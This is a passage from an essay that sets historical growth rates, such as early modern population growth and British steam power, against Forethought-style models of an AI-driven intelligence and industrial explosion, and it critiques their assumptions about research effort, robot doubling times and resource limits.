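| 1500–1700 | 3.9 million to 8.6 million | 0.39% |
| 1700–1820 | 8.6 million to 21.2 million | 0.76% |

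Even the first of these rates was fast to sustain for five centuries. If the world's population had grown by 0.14% a year for the six thousand years from 5000 BC, it would have multiplied more than four thousand times, whereas the usual estimates imply about fifty times. Someone with good figures in 1700 could therefore have seen that something had changed, but it would have been hard to be sure, because populations had also grown quickly for a century or so when recovering from plagues and wars.

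Output was a late but still useful signal of European power. How much warning it gave people also depended on where they lived. European dominance took more than two centuries to build, but Spanish forces and their local allies brought down the Aztec empire in about two years.

### Models of feedback

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, uses history mainly to help readers imagine speed. Its thought experiment compresses the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb test follows about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. People don't think any faster, so the effect is the same as if technology changed at its real pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The example shows why a tenfold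 acceleration would be dangerous, but it isn't evidence that one will happen, and MacAskill and Moorhouse don't present it as such.

Their evidence is a model of research effort. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, and that AI's contribution would grow at least 25-fold a year if current trends continued until it matched the human one. To find out what this would do to technology, they use the equation

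growth of technology = constant × *S*^0.75 × *A*^(−2.4)

where *S* is research effort and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents correspond to *a* and *b* in the earlier equation for ideas, and allow for duplicated work and rising difficulty. If effort grows by 4% a year, technology settles at a growth rate of 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25%. To make progress ten times as fast, effort first has to jump 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is about 10. It then has to grow by 40% a year to keep up with the rising difficulty. Over ten years that comes to

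21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

so a century of progress in a decade needs about 600 times as much research effort. In the cautious scenario, effort grows fivefold a year after AI matches human researchers, which makes it about ten million times as large after a decade. Even if shortages of laboratories and equipment raised the requirement to 10,000-fold, there would be plenty to spare.

This calculation depends on history, though not on the industrial transition, because its exponents are based on data for the American economy from 1930 to 2015. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the effective number of researchers rose roughly twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, and they apply the equation to a ten-millionfold rise. In a footnote, they test an alternative in which researchers gradually run out of work they can do in parallel. Both equations predict the same effect from a small increase in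 effort today. But with a ten-millionfold increase, technology grows only about 13 times as fast under the alternative, while the main equation gives a factor of about 180,000 if difficulty stays fixed. They concede that the case is no longer clear once difficulty also rises. We can't tell from past research which version is right, because nobody has ever increased research effort by nearly that much.

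Davidson and Hadshar (2025) apply a similar approach to factories in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they describe as a rough note. They do not infer speed from the Industrial Revolution. In the first of three stages, AI would tell each human worker in real time how to work better, which they guess could raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then take over the physical work, including making more robots. Finally, very small machines might build things atom by atom. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling.

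The pace of growth then depends on how quickly robots become cheaper to make. When their cost halves, the same factories can make twice as many, so the doubling time halves. Davidson and Hadshar expect a halving of cost to take between one and five doublings of the robot population. The table shows how long robots would take to start doubling in less than a month, assuming that the first doubling takes a year and nothing else slows growth.

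| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time until robots double in under a month | Growth in the number of robots by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 years | 16 times |
| 3 | 5.6 years | about 4,000 times |
| 5 | 9.4 years | about a million times |

The middle row uses their figure for the whole economy. In the last row, the number of robots would have to grow a millionfold before it doubled every month, and by then energy or materials could easily be the real limit.

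British steam power is a useful check on this reasoning. Steam capacity grew about 275-fold between 1800 and 1907, or roughly eight doublings. If growth had become twice as fast after every three doublings, the doubling time should have fallen from about fifteen years to between two and three. It stayed between 12 and 15 years throughout. Engines became better and cheaper, but people still had to build and operate them, and firms needed only so much power. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that machines have not multiplied explosively so far because they need human labour. If they are right, fully automated robot factories would remove the main constraint. But the steam figures show that cheaper machines are not enough, and that an explosion also requires removing nearly every other constraint.

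In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), the physicist Damon Binder uses input-output tables instead of learning curves. These tables record what each industry buys from the others, and Binder uses them to estimate how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. He gets a doubling time of roughly a year, even with heavy regulation. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week. Binder's method has the advantage of using measurements of real industries. But it assumes that labour is free, so it estimates how fast such an economy could grow, not how likely we are to get one.

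Davidson and Hadshar do rely on older history when they discuss natural resources. They expect the explosion to continue despite resource shortages, partly because shortages have "never capped GDP growth", as people have always found substitutes or used materials more efficiently. That is a fair description of the last two centuries, but not of England before 1600, where scarce land kept people poor for centuries until coal replaced much of what the land had supplied. AI engineers might find substitutes much faster than the English did, and the growth rates in these models depend on it.
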